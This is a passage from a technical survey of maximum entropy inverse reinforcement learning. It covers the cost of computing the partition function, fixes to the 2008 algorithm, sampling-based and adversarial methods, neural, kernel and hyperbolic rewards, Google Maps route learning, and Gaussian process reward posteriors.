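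The next step is to compute the local action probabilities, which are each road's share of the total at its junction. At A, the driver goes to B with probability 0.418/0.553, or 76%, and to C with probability 24%. At B, the driver goes directly to D 88% of the time and to C 12%. These probabilities are the soft policy, because log Z(s) is the soft value of s when transitions are certain and there is no discounting.

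The forward pass then follows these probabilities from the start to find the expected number of visits to each state. The driver visits B with probability 0.76, and C with probability 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.12 = 0.33. The expected number of lights is therefore 1.42. If the real driver averages 1.2 lights per trip, the gradient is 1.2 − 1.42 = −0.22, so the weight on lights should fall below −1.

Real maps have loops, so no order of junctions allows a single backward sweep. The algorithm repeats the update a large fixed number of times, and each repetition adds one more segment to the paths it counts. With |S| states, |A| actions per state and paths of up to L steps, a full pass takes up to about |S|²|A|L multiplications, because any action might lead to any state. Road networks need far fewer, since each action leads to only one segment. For 50-segment paths in Pittsburgh, a full pass takes about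 900,000 × 50 = 45 million multiplications.

The forward pass is also useful for nonlinear rewards. The gradient with respect to a single state's reward is again observed minus expected visits to that state, whatever function produced the reward. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to that function's parameters.

One practical problem is that the exponentials can exceed the range of computer arithmetic. A path with a total reward of −1,000 has a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which standard double precision rounds to zero. Snoswell and colleagues recommend storing logarithms and computing each sum as

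log Σ exp(xᵢ) = c + log Σ exp(xᵢ − c), where c is the largest xᵢ

The largest term inside the sum is then exactly 1.

### The original algorithm with random transitions

When transitions are random, the backward and forward passes of the 2008 algorithm do not fit together. The backward pass uses the 2008 formula, which lets the driver influence luck, but the forward pass uses the real transition probabilities. The mountain pass that is clear half of the time shows the mismatch:

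| Calculation | Expected visits to a clear pass | Expected visits to a blocked pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 formula, summed exactly | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 2008 algorithm | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The gradient depends on the visits in the first row, but the algorithm computes those in the second. Snoswell and colleagues prove that the two differ in general, using an example in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The algorithm then predicts equal visits to all states whatever the reward, although the formula assigns higher probability to paths through high-reward states. Ziebart confirmed to them that the published algorithm is approximate.

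There are two ways to make the passes consistent. The maximum causal entropy model changes the backward pass so that it averages soft values over the possible next states, and keeps the forward pass. Snoswell and colleagues keep the 2008 formula and replace the forward pass. Their algorithm computes α(s), the total weight of all path beginnings that end at s, and β(s), the total weight of all continuations from s. These weights include the transition probabilities. The probability of a particular transition at a particular time is then

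α(s) × (weight of the transition) × β(s′) / Z

In the basic version, demonstrations of different lengths need separate backward calculations, which raises the time complexity to |S|²|A|L². To avoid this, Snoswell and colleagues add an artificial state with no reward and extend every shorter path with visits to it. All paths then have the same length, so one backward pass is enough and the time complexity returns to |S|²|A|L. This made the algorithm about 10 times faster on a small grid and about 100 times faster on a larger one.

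They compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a 16-state grid of slippery ice, using 50 demonstrations. They measured error as true value lost, summed over states. It was 55.2 for the exact algorithm, 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for a version revised in 2010. The exact algorithm's error did not fall to zero even with many more demonstrations. It did reach zero when the demonstrations included only successful trips, although the optimal policy succeeds only about 82% of the time. We would expect this from a risk-seeking formula that treats a slip as partly the traveller's choice, because exact computation does not correct the formula.

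Snoswell and colleagues also fitted the model to taxi trips in Porto, on a map with 292,604 road segments. Training took about 8 hours on a 24-core workstation. The exact algorithm predicted routes better than always choosing the shortest route, while the 2008 algorithm did far worse. Random transitions cannot explain the 2008 algorithm's poor result, because transitions on this map are deterministic. The cause may be that the forward step printed in the 2008 paper has its indices reversed, so that probability flows from each road to the roads leading into it. Ziebart and colleagues got good results in Pittsburgh, which suggests that their own code did not have this error.

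### Predicting taxi routes in Pittsburgh

The Pittsburgh taxi data contained about 13,000 trips. Ziebart and colleagues removed roughly 30% of them for being too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403, giving each model the start and destination:

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
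|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based (Boltzmann) | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Lowest-cost route, action-based weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning, which Ziebart and colleagues criticised, does not assign probabilities to routes. The maximum entropy model's advantage was statistically significant on every measure, but it led the best alternative in matched distance by only about one percentage point. Its advantage in log probability was larger in practical terms, since it gave a typical trip about e¹·⁰⁶, or 2.9, times the probability that the action-based model did.

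The log probabilities are harder to interpret than the route matches. Ziebart and colleagues describe them as results for the training trips in the text, but as results for withheld trips in the table. They also summed over a fixed class of "reasonably good" paths instead of all possible paths. Summing over all paths requires separate passes for each destination, and one sweep through the roughly 1,850 training trips could take over 100 billion multiplications at 50 segments per trip. Using the fixed class was faster and excluded many routes that go round in circles. The log-likelihood remains concave, but the model gives zero probability to every path outside the class and more to those inside it. Some of its lead in log probability may therefore come from considering fewer routes.

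### Continuous states and the local approximation

Unlike a road network, a robot arm doesn't come with a discrete list of states. Its state includes the angle and velocity of every joint, so a seven-joint arm's state has 14 dimensions. Dividing each dimension into only ten intervals would produce 10¹⁴ states. Dynamic programming keeps the computation from growing exponentially with path length, but it still has to process every state.

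Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, replace the sum over all paths with an approximation around each demonstration. They assume that transitions are certain, so the starting state and the list of actions a determine the whole path. Let R(a) be its total reward, g the gradient of R at the demonstrated actions, and H the matrix of second derivatives. For nearby actions ã,

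R(ã) ≈ R(a) + gᵀ(ã − a) + ½ (ã − a)ᵀH(ã − a)

Z is now the integral of an exponentiated quadratic, which has a known formula. The approximate log-likelihood is

log P(a) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (n/2) log 2π

where n is the number of action values in the path. The first term is zero if the demonstration is exactly at a peak of the reward and negative if it is on a slope. The second term is larger when the peak is sharper. The fitted reward therefore makes small changes to the demonstrated actions costly. This is a Laplace approximation to the distribution over paths, not over rewards.

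The approximation leaves out reward peaks other than the one near the demonstrated path. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on either side, and the best path on the right has a total reward 2 higher than the best path on the left. The two peaks have the same shape, and the demonstrator takes the best path on the left. The approximation gives this path the probability it would have if the right side did not exist. The true log-likelihood is lower than the approximate one by log(1 + e²) = 2.13. Raising the reward on the right would reduce the true likelihood but leave the approximation unchanged.

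This bias helps if the demonstrator plans only locally. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but chooses a poor route overall. On a navigation task with such demonstrations, their method converged to the correct policy, while maximum entropy IRL on a grid did not. But Arenz, in *Inverse Optimal Control*, notes that if the demonstrations are the best available, the comparisons with distant paths are valid and would make the inferred reward more accurate.

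Calculating H⁻¹g takes time proportional to the cube of the path length. Levine and Koltun reduce this to linear time with a second approximation, which ignores the curvature of the dynamics. Their method worked on simulated arms with up to eight links, or 16 state dimensions, while the grid version became impractical beyond two links. The features must be differentiable, so a penalty that switches on abruptly at the edge of a lane is a poor fit. The formula is also undefined when the demonstration lies in a valley of the reward. Levine and Koltun therefore start the search with an added artificial reward that turns valleys into peaks, then gradually remove it.

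The same approximation works with a Gaussian process (GP) reward. Levine and Koltun learn the rewards at a small set of inducing points and use the GP's mean as the reward everywhere else. With a smooth kernel, they can differentiate this mean twice to obtain g and H. The approximate likelihood replaces the exact one, while the GP prior stays the same. Using only the mean also avoids the integral over rewards, which is a separate problem from approximating the likelihood.

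In a test on a two-link arm, the only features were the coordinates of the arm's tip, and the true reward was not linear in them. Only the GP version learned the reward. The GP version also learned three driving styles from sixteen 13-second human demonstrations. For the aggressive style, its average speed was 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h for the human. For tailgating, the match was less close, with 97.5 km/h for the learned style and 115.3 km/h for the human.

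### Estimating Z from sampled paths

The local approximation requires a model of how actions change the state. Importance sampling can instead use paths recorded from a real robot. If q(ζ) is the probability of drawing path ζ, then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(r(ζⱼ)) / q(ζⱼ)

for M sampled paths, where r(ζ) is the total reward of a path. Dividing by q corrects for drawing some paths more often than others. The average of this estimate over many repetitions is exactly Z, but a single estimate can be far off.

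Suppose there are 1,000 routes, one with a reward of 0 and the rest with a reward of −10. The true Z is 1.045. If we draw 50 routes at random, there is a 95% chance of missing the good one, and the estimate is then 0.045. If we draw the good route once, the estimate is about 20. The estimate is usually far too low, so the estimated log Z is too low on average and the likelihood looks too high.

The ideal q is proportional to exp(r(ζ)), because every sample then gives exactly Z. But sampling from this distribution requires the soft policy, which takes a lot of computation. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) approaches the ideal q gradually. Each iteration runs the current controller on the robot, adds the new paths to the sample, updates the reward using the weighted estimate, and slightly improves the controller under the new reward. The controller also receives an entropy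 bonus, so its paths should approach the ideal distribution. The method fits simple local models of the dynamics to the samples, so it needs no model in advance.

If the sample contains no paths like the demonstrations, the search can raise the reward of the demonstrated paths without raising the estimate of Z, and the estimated log-likelihood grows without limit. Finn and colleagues report that this happened frequently with small batches. They add the demonstrations to the sample to prevent it. The probability q of a human demonstration is unknown, so they estimate it by fitting a single Gaussian to the demonstrations.

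Finn and colleagues tested these choices on a simulated point mass with a known path distribution. The KL divergence from the correct distribution, summed over 100 time steps, was 231 with the true demonstration probabilities and 273 with the fitted Gaussian, so the approximation added little error. Two other changes left the average path roughly right, so comparing averages alone would not have revealed the errors they caused. Dropping the importance weights, as some earlier methods did, produced far too much variation, and removing the entropy bonus reduced the variation to zero.

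Finn and colleagues also taught a PR2 robot to place a plate in a rack and pour almonds into a cup, from 20 and 30 human demonstrations respectively. Guided cost learning always placed the plate successfully, while an earlier method that does not adapt its sampling distribution never did. In the pouring task, guided cost learning got 84.7% of the almonds into the cup and the earlier method got 10%. But a new controller trained from scratch on the learned reward achieved only 34%, so for this harder task the original controller was more useful than the reward. They attribute the drop to the sampling distribution, which makes the learned reward accurate only near the paths the robot has tried.

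Gleave and Toyer point out that guided cost learning uses the 2008 model. Better sampling would not remove that model's risk-seeking bias when transitions are random.

### Training a classifier in place of computing Z

Adversarial IRL turns the problem into a contest between a policy and a classifier. The classifier tries to distinguish demonstrated actions from the policy's actions, and the policy learns to make this harder. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the classifier a special form:

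D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

D is the estimated probability that an action came from the demonstrator, π is the current policy, and f is a learned function. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). Maximising this reward is the same as maximising f plus an entropy bonus.

Suppose the demonstrator takes an action 90% of the time in some state, the policy takes it 50% of the time, and both visit the state equally often. The best classifier D outputs 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. The policy's reward for the action is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, so it learns to take the action more often. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, D is one half everywhere and f is the log of the demonstrator's action probability, which is Q − V under the maximum entropy model. The normalising term is inside f, so the algorithm never has to calculate it separately.

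Finn and others had earlier proposed applying the classifier to whole paths, but Fu and colleagues found that this worked badly because of high variance. A path's probability is a product over its steps, so a 10% error at each of 100 steps can compound to a factor of about 14,000. In a simulated four-legged walking task with 50 demonstrations, the whole-path version scored 461 and the single-action version scored 1,239, compared with 1,538 for the expert.

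The method is more stable but biased. The classifier's gradient equals the likelihood gradient only when the policy is optimal for the current reward, but in practice the algorithm updates the policy a little at a time. Gleave and Toyer note that f may not equal Q − V for any reward during training, so the equivalence does not prove that the algorithm converges. They also warn that many implementations wrongly give zero reward for all time after an episode ends. If the network can produce only positive rewards, the policy then learns to prolong the episode whatever the demonstrations contain. This can look like success in a task where the robot only has to avoid falling.

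Even at convergence, f describes good actions in the training environment and may not transfer to a new one. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into a reward g and a correction based on a second function h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

In the ideal case, h learns the soft value and g learns the reward, both up to constants. The test was to disable two of the walking robot's legs and train a new policy on the learned g. The new policy scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied directly from the original robot.

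### Recent attempts to reduce the cost

The sum over paths, Z, still takes a lot of computation. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on guided cost learning, still calls Z the main computational challenge in maximum entropy IRL. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes training a policy inside every round of reward learning as computationally demanding and unstable, especially with continuous states and actions.

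*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) reduces the computation by replacing Z with a sum over the demonstration and a small set of other observed paths. The inferred reward then depends on which paths are in the set. If none of them runs a red light, for example, the likelihood contains no direct evidence about the penalty for doing so. The method is designed to generate informative paths and assign each a weight.

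Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, avoid the repeated policy training altogether. Under the maximum entropy model, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). V does not depend on the action, so if actions are continuous, the derivative of log π with respect to the action equals the derivative of Q. Chen and colleagues estimate this derivative with a diffusion policy, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into expert actions. They fit Q to the derivative and then estimate V. Adding a constant to Q in any state would leave the derivative unchanged, so a second stage estimates an offset for each state. The last stage rearranges the soft Bellman equation to obtain the reward:

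r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

On four sets of simulated control tasks, this method was generally two to three times faster than the fastest alternatives, and the recovered rewards were as good or better. It relies on the demonstrator following the soft policy exactly, and on a diffusion policy trained only on the demonstrator's actions. It no longer needs a sum over whole paths, but it still has to use sampling to estimate V, a log-sum-exp over actions.

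## Nonlinear rewards fitted as a single best estimate

The likelihood in maximum entropy IRL depends only on the reward of each state, so a nonlinear reward does not by itself make the method intractable. Gradient ascent can fit a neural network reward with the same planning computation used for a linear one, as long as we want only the best-fitting network and not a posterior.

### Why a weighted sum can fail

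Suppose a driver prefers the highway outside rush hour and local roads during it. Let x₁ be 1 on the highway and 0 on local roads, and let x₂ be 1 in rush hour and 0 otherwise. The driver's reward is 1 when exactly one feature is 1, a pattern called exclusive-or:

| | Off-peak | Rush hour |
|---|---|---|
| Local roads | 0 | 1 |
| Highway | 1 | 0 |

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, switching from local roads to the highway changes it by the same amount, θ₁, at any time of day. The true change is +1 off-peak and −1 in rush hour, so no choice of weights can fit both.

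Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature solves the problem, because r = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. But the designer has to know in advance which combinations matter, and nine two-valued features already have 512 possible combinations. A neural network can learn the combinations from data. For this driver, two hidden units are enough:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), r = h₁ − 2h₂

### Passing the gradient through the network

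The chain rule converts the differences between observed and expected state visits into the gradient of the log-likelihood L for any parameter θⱼ of the reward function:

∂L/∂θⱼ = Σ ( observed visits to s − expected visits to s ) × ∂r(s)/∂θⱼ

where the sum covers all states. If the reward is linear, ∂r(s)/∂θⱼ is the feature xⱼ(s), and the formula gives observed minus expected feature counts as before. When transitions are random, the formula holds on average but not exactly for a finite set of demonstrations.

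On the small map with traffic lights at B and C, suppose the reward of −1 per light becomes r = −w nᵖ, where n is the number of lights. At the starting values w = 1 and p = 1, the expected visits are still 0.76 to B, which has one light, and 0.33 to C, which has two. If the real driver averages 0.90 visits to B and 0.15 to C, the differences are +0.14 and −0.18. Multiplying these by the derivatives of r and summing over the two places gives a gradient of 0.22 for w and 0.26 for p, with no extra planning for the second parameter. Both parameters should therefore rise.

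In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) used this gradient to train neural networks. At each step, the network computes a reward for every state, and the usual backward and forward passes give the expected visits. Backpropagation converts the differences between demonstrated and expected visits into a gradient for every weight. Each step requires solving the planning problem once, regardless of the number of weights. The original linear method is the special case of a network with a single linear output.

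### What the network gives up

The log-likelihood is no longer concave in the parameters. In the rush-hour network, swapping the two hidden units and their weights leaves the reward unchanged, so two different settings fit equally well. Averaging the two settings gives r = −max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), which wrongly makes local roads off-peak the best option. The average therefore fits worse than either setting, which could not happen if the log-likelihood were concave. Without concavity, gradient ascent can stop at a poor solution, and the result may depend on the starting weights.

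Barnes and colleagues (2023) give a related guarantee about when Z is finite in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Z is finite if the matrix of exponentiated rewards for moves between states other than the destination has a largest eigenvalue below 1. This eigenvalue measures how fast the total weight of paths grows with each extra step. For linear rewards, they prove that the reward weights meeting this condition form a convex set, so any setting between two that meet it also meets it. The proof does not cover neural networks. In practice, they saw sudden jumps in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and controlled them through careful initialisation, learning rates and stopping rules.

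A flexible network can also fit chance patterns in the demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues penalize large weights, which is equivalent to placing a prior on the weights and finding the peak of the posterior. This discourages extreme rewards but gives no measure of uncertainty. The network outputs a reward for every state, including states unlike any in the demonstrations, and we can't tell from the reward alone whether it is well supported or a guess.

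### Early results on two grid worlds

Wulfmeier and colleagues first tested their method on Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects introduced by Levine and colleagues. The features are distances to the nearest object of each colour. The reward is positive where the first colour is within 3 cells and the second is within 2, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy with 30% random actions. The linear model could not represent this reward well. GPIRL, the Gaussian process method, learned it from few demonstrations, and a network with two hidden layers needed more demonstrations to match GPIRL. The network overfitted slightly more than GPIRL when the researchers added irrelevant colours.

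They then introduced a harder task, binary world. Every cell is randomly red or blue, and a state's nine features are the colours in the 3×3 neighbourhood around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if five are, and zero otherwise.

This task is difficult for a kernel that assumes similar features mean similar rewards. Changing one red cell to blue can turn the best kind of state into the worst. Two different patterns with four blue cells always differ in at least two places, so the patterns most similar to a good one are never good themselves. A network can avoid the problem by counting. If n is the number of blue cells, four hidden units are enough to give +1 at four, −1 at five and 0 elsewhere:

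r = max(0, n−3) − 3 max(0, n−4) + 3 max(0, n−5) − max(0, n−6)

In the experiments, the network recovered the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations. GPIRL estimated the reward correctly for some familiar patterns but was inaccurate on new ones, and its reward map was too smooth. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that GPIRL would need many more demonstrations to estimate the reward for all 512 patterns. Binary world was a favourable test for the network because the reward depends on a simple count that hidden units can compute. Jin and colleagues later used the same task to test whether a deep Gaussian process could also learn such a representation.

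Wulfmeier and colleagues also replaced the prepared features with only the object or colour in each cell. A five-layer network took these as input and combined information from neighbouring cells itself. This network needed more demonstrations but approached the performance of the version with ideal features. *Watch This* (2016) applied the method to path planning in cities, using sensor measurements as the network's input.

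### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues trained rewards for Google Maps on 110 million recorded trips, using a road network with 200 million states. They divided the world into regions and fitted a separate reward in each. They compared a linear reward (about 3,900 parameters across all regions), a neural network (about 144,000), and a separate correction for every connection between road segments (about 360 million). The table shows results for car trips in nine metropolitan areas. They fitted all of the rewards with maximum entropy IRL except the hand-tuned baseline, which combines travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

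| Reward | Routes matched exactly | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | 42.7% | none |
| Linear | 45.2% | 4.44 |
| Neural network | 45.4% | 3.73 |
| Separate corrections | 49.2% | 26.75 |
| Network plus corrections | 50.1% | 2.89 |

The neural network matched barely more routes than the linear reward, but it assigned roughly twice the probability to a typical driver's route. Most of the gain in matched routes came from the separate corrections. On their own, these predicted route probabilities very poorly, so choosing the right route does not ensure a good prediction of the range of drivers' behaviour.

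The corrections also don't transfer to a new road, and some of them have little to do with drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large positive correction for that segment, which cancelled the error. A correction of zero could mean either that many trips agreed with the baseline or that no trip went near the road, and a posterior would distinguish the two cases.

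To reduce planning time, Barnes and colleagues use the soft policy for only the first H steps and then assume the driver follows the best remaining route. An unlimited H gives maximum entropy IRL, H = 1 gives the Boltzmann model and H = 0 gives maximum margin planning. H = 10 matched the most routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL, though its lead in matched routes was only about 0.2 percentage points. They suggest people may consider many routes nearby and approximate the rest of the trip.

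They also merge road segments that have only one exit, adding up their features. This is exact for a linear reward but approximate for a neural network, because the network's output for summed features is not generally the sum of its outputs for the individual segments. Merging, together with another change to the graph, made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on accuracy.

The final worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years to train and raised the share of car routes matched exactly from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The gain was about 24% for mopeds and scooters, which were tested only in the nine areas. Once trained, the system stores one reward per connection and answers route requests with ordinary graph search, so it requires only a point estimate.

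### Kernel rewards with linear parameters

A reward can be nonlinear in the features while remaining linear in its parameters. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, build the reward mainly from a weighted sum of kernel values:

r(z) = Σ αᵢ k(z, zᵢ)

Here z describes the state, the action and the distribution of the population, and each zᵢ is a fixed reference point. The algorithm learns the weights αᵢ, and the kernel values play the same role as features in a linear reward. Anahtarci and colleagues prove that any weights at which the gradient is zero solve the original maximum causal entropy problem, so the objective has no poor local maxima.

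Their example is a traffic game with so many drivers that each responds only to the overall level of congestion. There are four congestion levels and two routes. Drivers prefer the main road in light traffic and the alternative in heavy traffic, much like the rush-hour driver above. The linear model adds separate terms for congestion, route and population:

| Congestion | Expert takes main road | Linear reward | Kernel reward |
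|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 85% | 73% | 85% |
| Light to medium | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Medium to heavy | 45% | 58% | 45% |
| Heavy | 20% | 48% | 20% |

The linear reward gives the main road the same advantage at every congestion level, so its predictions vary only because the routes lead to different future traffic. The linear reward, with 10 parameters, had a policy error of 11.60%, while the kernel reward, with 12 parameters, had an error of 0.10%.

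This comparison shows the limits of an additive reward, but it is weak evidence that the kernel generalises. The kernel has eight reference points, one for every combination of congestion level and route, so it can fit each one separately. Anahtarci and colleagues left interaction terms out of the linear model because they would have made a perfect fit trivial. They also calculated the expert's statistics exactly instead of estimating them from a sample of trips. Alkır and colleagues have since extended the kernel method to long-run average rewards and report a close match to expert behaviour in a simulated consumer-choice problem.

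### Distance in hyperbolic space

Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow features to interact using far fewer parameters than a network. Their reward is −½d², where d is the distance between the state's features x and a learned point θ. With ordinary distance, this is a sum of separate terms for each feature, so there are no interactions. They instead use hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with radius. In its standard form, with curvature −1, the distance is

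d = arcosh( √(1 + ‖θ‖²) √(1 + ‖x‖²) − θ · x )

For example, when θ is (0, 0), moving one feature from 0 to 1 lowers the reward by 0.39, and moving the second feature to 1 as well lowers it by only another 0.27. With ordinary distance, each move would lower it by 0.5. The effect of one feature therefore depends on the other, but the reward still has only one peak, at θ, so no choice of θ can reproduce the rush-hour driver's exclusive-or reward with the features coded as above.

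On Objectworld with 50 objects, the hyperbolic rewards had lower expected value differences than both the linear reward and Wulfmeier and colleagues' network, including in new environments. The best version had a curvature of −4. Rusu and colleagues then modelled 26 visitors' paths through a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, using the visitor's distances to 13 exhibits and two position coordinates as features. The same hyperbolic version, with 15 parameters, predicted the paths better than a network with 1,601 parameters. This is encouraging for small data sets, but the test used only four paths.

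They also measured how strongly each pair of exhibits interacted in the fitted reward. In the hyperbolic models, pairs that interacted more strongly tended to be ones that the same visitors approached closely, even after accounting for the distance between the exhibits. The linear and ordinary-distance rewards showed no such relationship, but neither could have, because they cannot represent interactions. The network can represent them, but the one fitted to the museum data showed no interactions.

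### The reward implicit in a language model

Point-estimate IRL can also be used to study what a language model learned from training. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. For each of 20,000 prompts, they paired an output from the original model with one from the trained model and treated the trained model's output as preferred.

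They treat each output as a single action, so there is no sum over paths. If Δ is the reward of the preferred output minus the reward of the other, the probability of the observed preference is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/τ)), where τ controls how random the choice is. A separate, fixed model converts the text into a numerical summary, and a two-layer network computes the reward from that summary.

Their main change is to give extra weight to "failures", meaning pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The algorithm can identify these from its own scores or with help from true toxicity labels. The table shows results for the 410-million-parameter model. AUC is the chance that the reward ranks a random acceptable output above a random toxic one. STARC measures how far the learned reward is from the true reward, ignoring differences in scale and offset.

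| Maximum entropy method | AUC (higher is better) | STARC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures identified from scores | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Failures identified with labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

The version that classified outputs best recovered a reward further from the true one than the standard method did. In their discussion, Patel and colleagues credit this version with the lowest STARC error, but their reported figures contradict that. The version closest to the true reward used toxicity labels, which someone investigating a model with unknown goals would not have.

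Patel and colleagues also retrained a language model with the recovered rewards. About 6% of its outputs were toxic with the failure-based reward, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. The recovered reward was therefore useful for reducing toxicity. But the data came only from prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, so the reward may not capture the model's other preferences, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge.

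## Gaussian process rewards and the integral with no closed form

Training a neural network by gradient ascent gives one reward function and no measure of how well the demonstrations support it. A Gaussian process (GP) prior makes a full posterior possible in principle, but normalising it requires the evidence:

P(𝒟 | X) = ∫ P(𝒟 | r) P(r | X) dr

Here r is the vector of rewards for all states, and X contains the states' features. The prior P(r | X) is Gaussian, but the likelihood P(𝒟 | r) depends on r through planning, and the integral has no known closed form.

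### Why planning spoils the Gaussian

The maximum entropy likelihood is the exponential of Σ ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) over the recorded choices. With a reward that depends only on the state, the soft value is

V(s) = log Σ exp( r(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) )

where the outer sum covers actions and the inner sum covers next states. The inner sum causes no difficulty, because a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is not. Each V(s′) is itself a logarithm of this kind, so every further step of planning nests one inside another.

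When transitions are certain and there is no discounting, the nesting disappears and a path's probability is exp(total reward)/Z. The numerator is easy to average. For example, if a path's total reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, the average of its exponential is e². The full expression is hard to average because Z also contains the rewards of all the other paths.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with the Boltzmann model, which uses optimal values instead of soft ones. They note that the average of a softmax over jointly Gaussian values has no known closed form. The ordinary Bellman equation also doesn't preserve Gaussians, because it takes a maximum. For example, the larger of two independent Gaussian rewards, each with mean 0 and variance 4, has mean 1.13 and a skewed distribution.

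Brute-force integration is impractical beyond a few states. A 32-by-32 grid has 1,024 unknown rewards, so trying every combination of ten values per reward would require 10¹⁰²⁴ likelihood evaluations, each of which involves solving a planning problem.

### A case small enough to check

The difficulty remains even with no planning at all. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads each morning, and nothing later depends on the choice. Let d be the reward of the first road minus the reward of the second, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 4. The driver takes the first road three days in a row. The evidence is

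P(𝒟) = ∫ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)⁻³ N(d; 0, 4) dd

where N(d; 0, 4) is the prior density. With one unknown, quadrature (adding up the integrand on a grid) gives the answer to any accuracy we like. Even a grid of whole numbers from −9 to 9 gives 0.273. Weighting the same sum by d and d² gives the posterior's mean, 2.05, and its standard deviation, 1.34.

For the Laplace approximation, we first find the peak by setting the derivative of the log posterior to zero:

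−d/4 + 3/(1 + eᵈ) = 0

The solution is d = 1.76. The curvature there is 0.626, so the fitted Gaussian has variance 1/0.626 = 1.60 and standard deviation 1.26. Its estimate of the evidence is the height of the integrand at the peak times the width of the fitted Gaussian:

0.0841 × √(2π × 1.60) = 0.267

| | Quadrature | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of d | 2.05 | 1.76 |
| Standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.26 |
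| Chance that the second road is really better | 4.7% | 8.2% |
| Evidence | 0.273 | 0.267 |

The posterior is skewed because three choices of the first road make negative values of d implausible but hardly distinguish d = 4 from d = 6, so only the prior limits the upper tail. The Laplace estimate of the evidence is only about 2% too low, which is accurate enough for many comparisons between kernels. But the Laplace approximation gives nearly twice the correct probability that the first road is worse.

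This small problem is the same as binary classification with a GP, where d is the hidden function and the choice is the class label. *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) compares several Gaussian approximations on an example with two data points. The KL divergence between the posterior and the Laplace approximation was 0.557, compared with 0.118 for the best possible Gaussian.

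The error can be much larger with many unknowns. Kuss and Rasmussen, in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, point out that most of the probability of a high-dimensional Gaussian lies in a thin shell far from its centre. Observations rule out parts of the shell. The posterior mean moves towards what is left, but the posterior peak stays near the centre, so a Gaussian fitted at the peak covers regions with almost no probability. When they classified handwritten 3s and 5s, the Laplace approximation gave one image an 18% chance of belonging to a class. Expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian by matching means and variances, gave it less than 0.1% and agreed closely with long sampling runs. The two methods gave similar results when the prior variance was small. A Gaussian process prior over the rewards of a thousand states is also a high-dimensional Gaussian,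 so the Laplace approximation may be poor when the prior allows large rewards.

### Rewards at a few chosen points

GPIRL, the 2011 method of Levine and colleagues, avoids the full integral and describes the reward function by its values at a small set of inducing points, which are locations in feature space. The matrix Xᵤ holds their features and the vector u holds their rewards. These rewards are unobserved, so GPIRL estimates u along with the kernel.

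The kernel has a separate relevance weight ξₖ for each feature:

k(x, x′) = β exp( −½ Σ ξₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)² )

Suppose two road segments differ by 2 units in one feature and are otherwise the same. If that feature's weight is 1, the correlation between their rewards is 0.14, so the rewards can be very different. If the weight is 0.01, the correlation is 0.98 and the feature hardly matters. Learning the weights therefore means learning which features the demonstrator cares about.

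Given u, the GP determines a Gaussian distribution for the rewards of all states, with

mean = Kᵣᵤ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ u

covariance = Kᵣᵣ − Kᵣᵤ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ Kᵤᵣ

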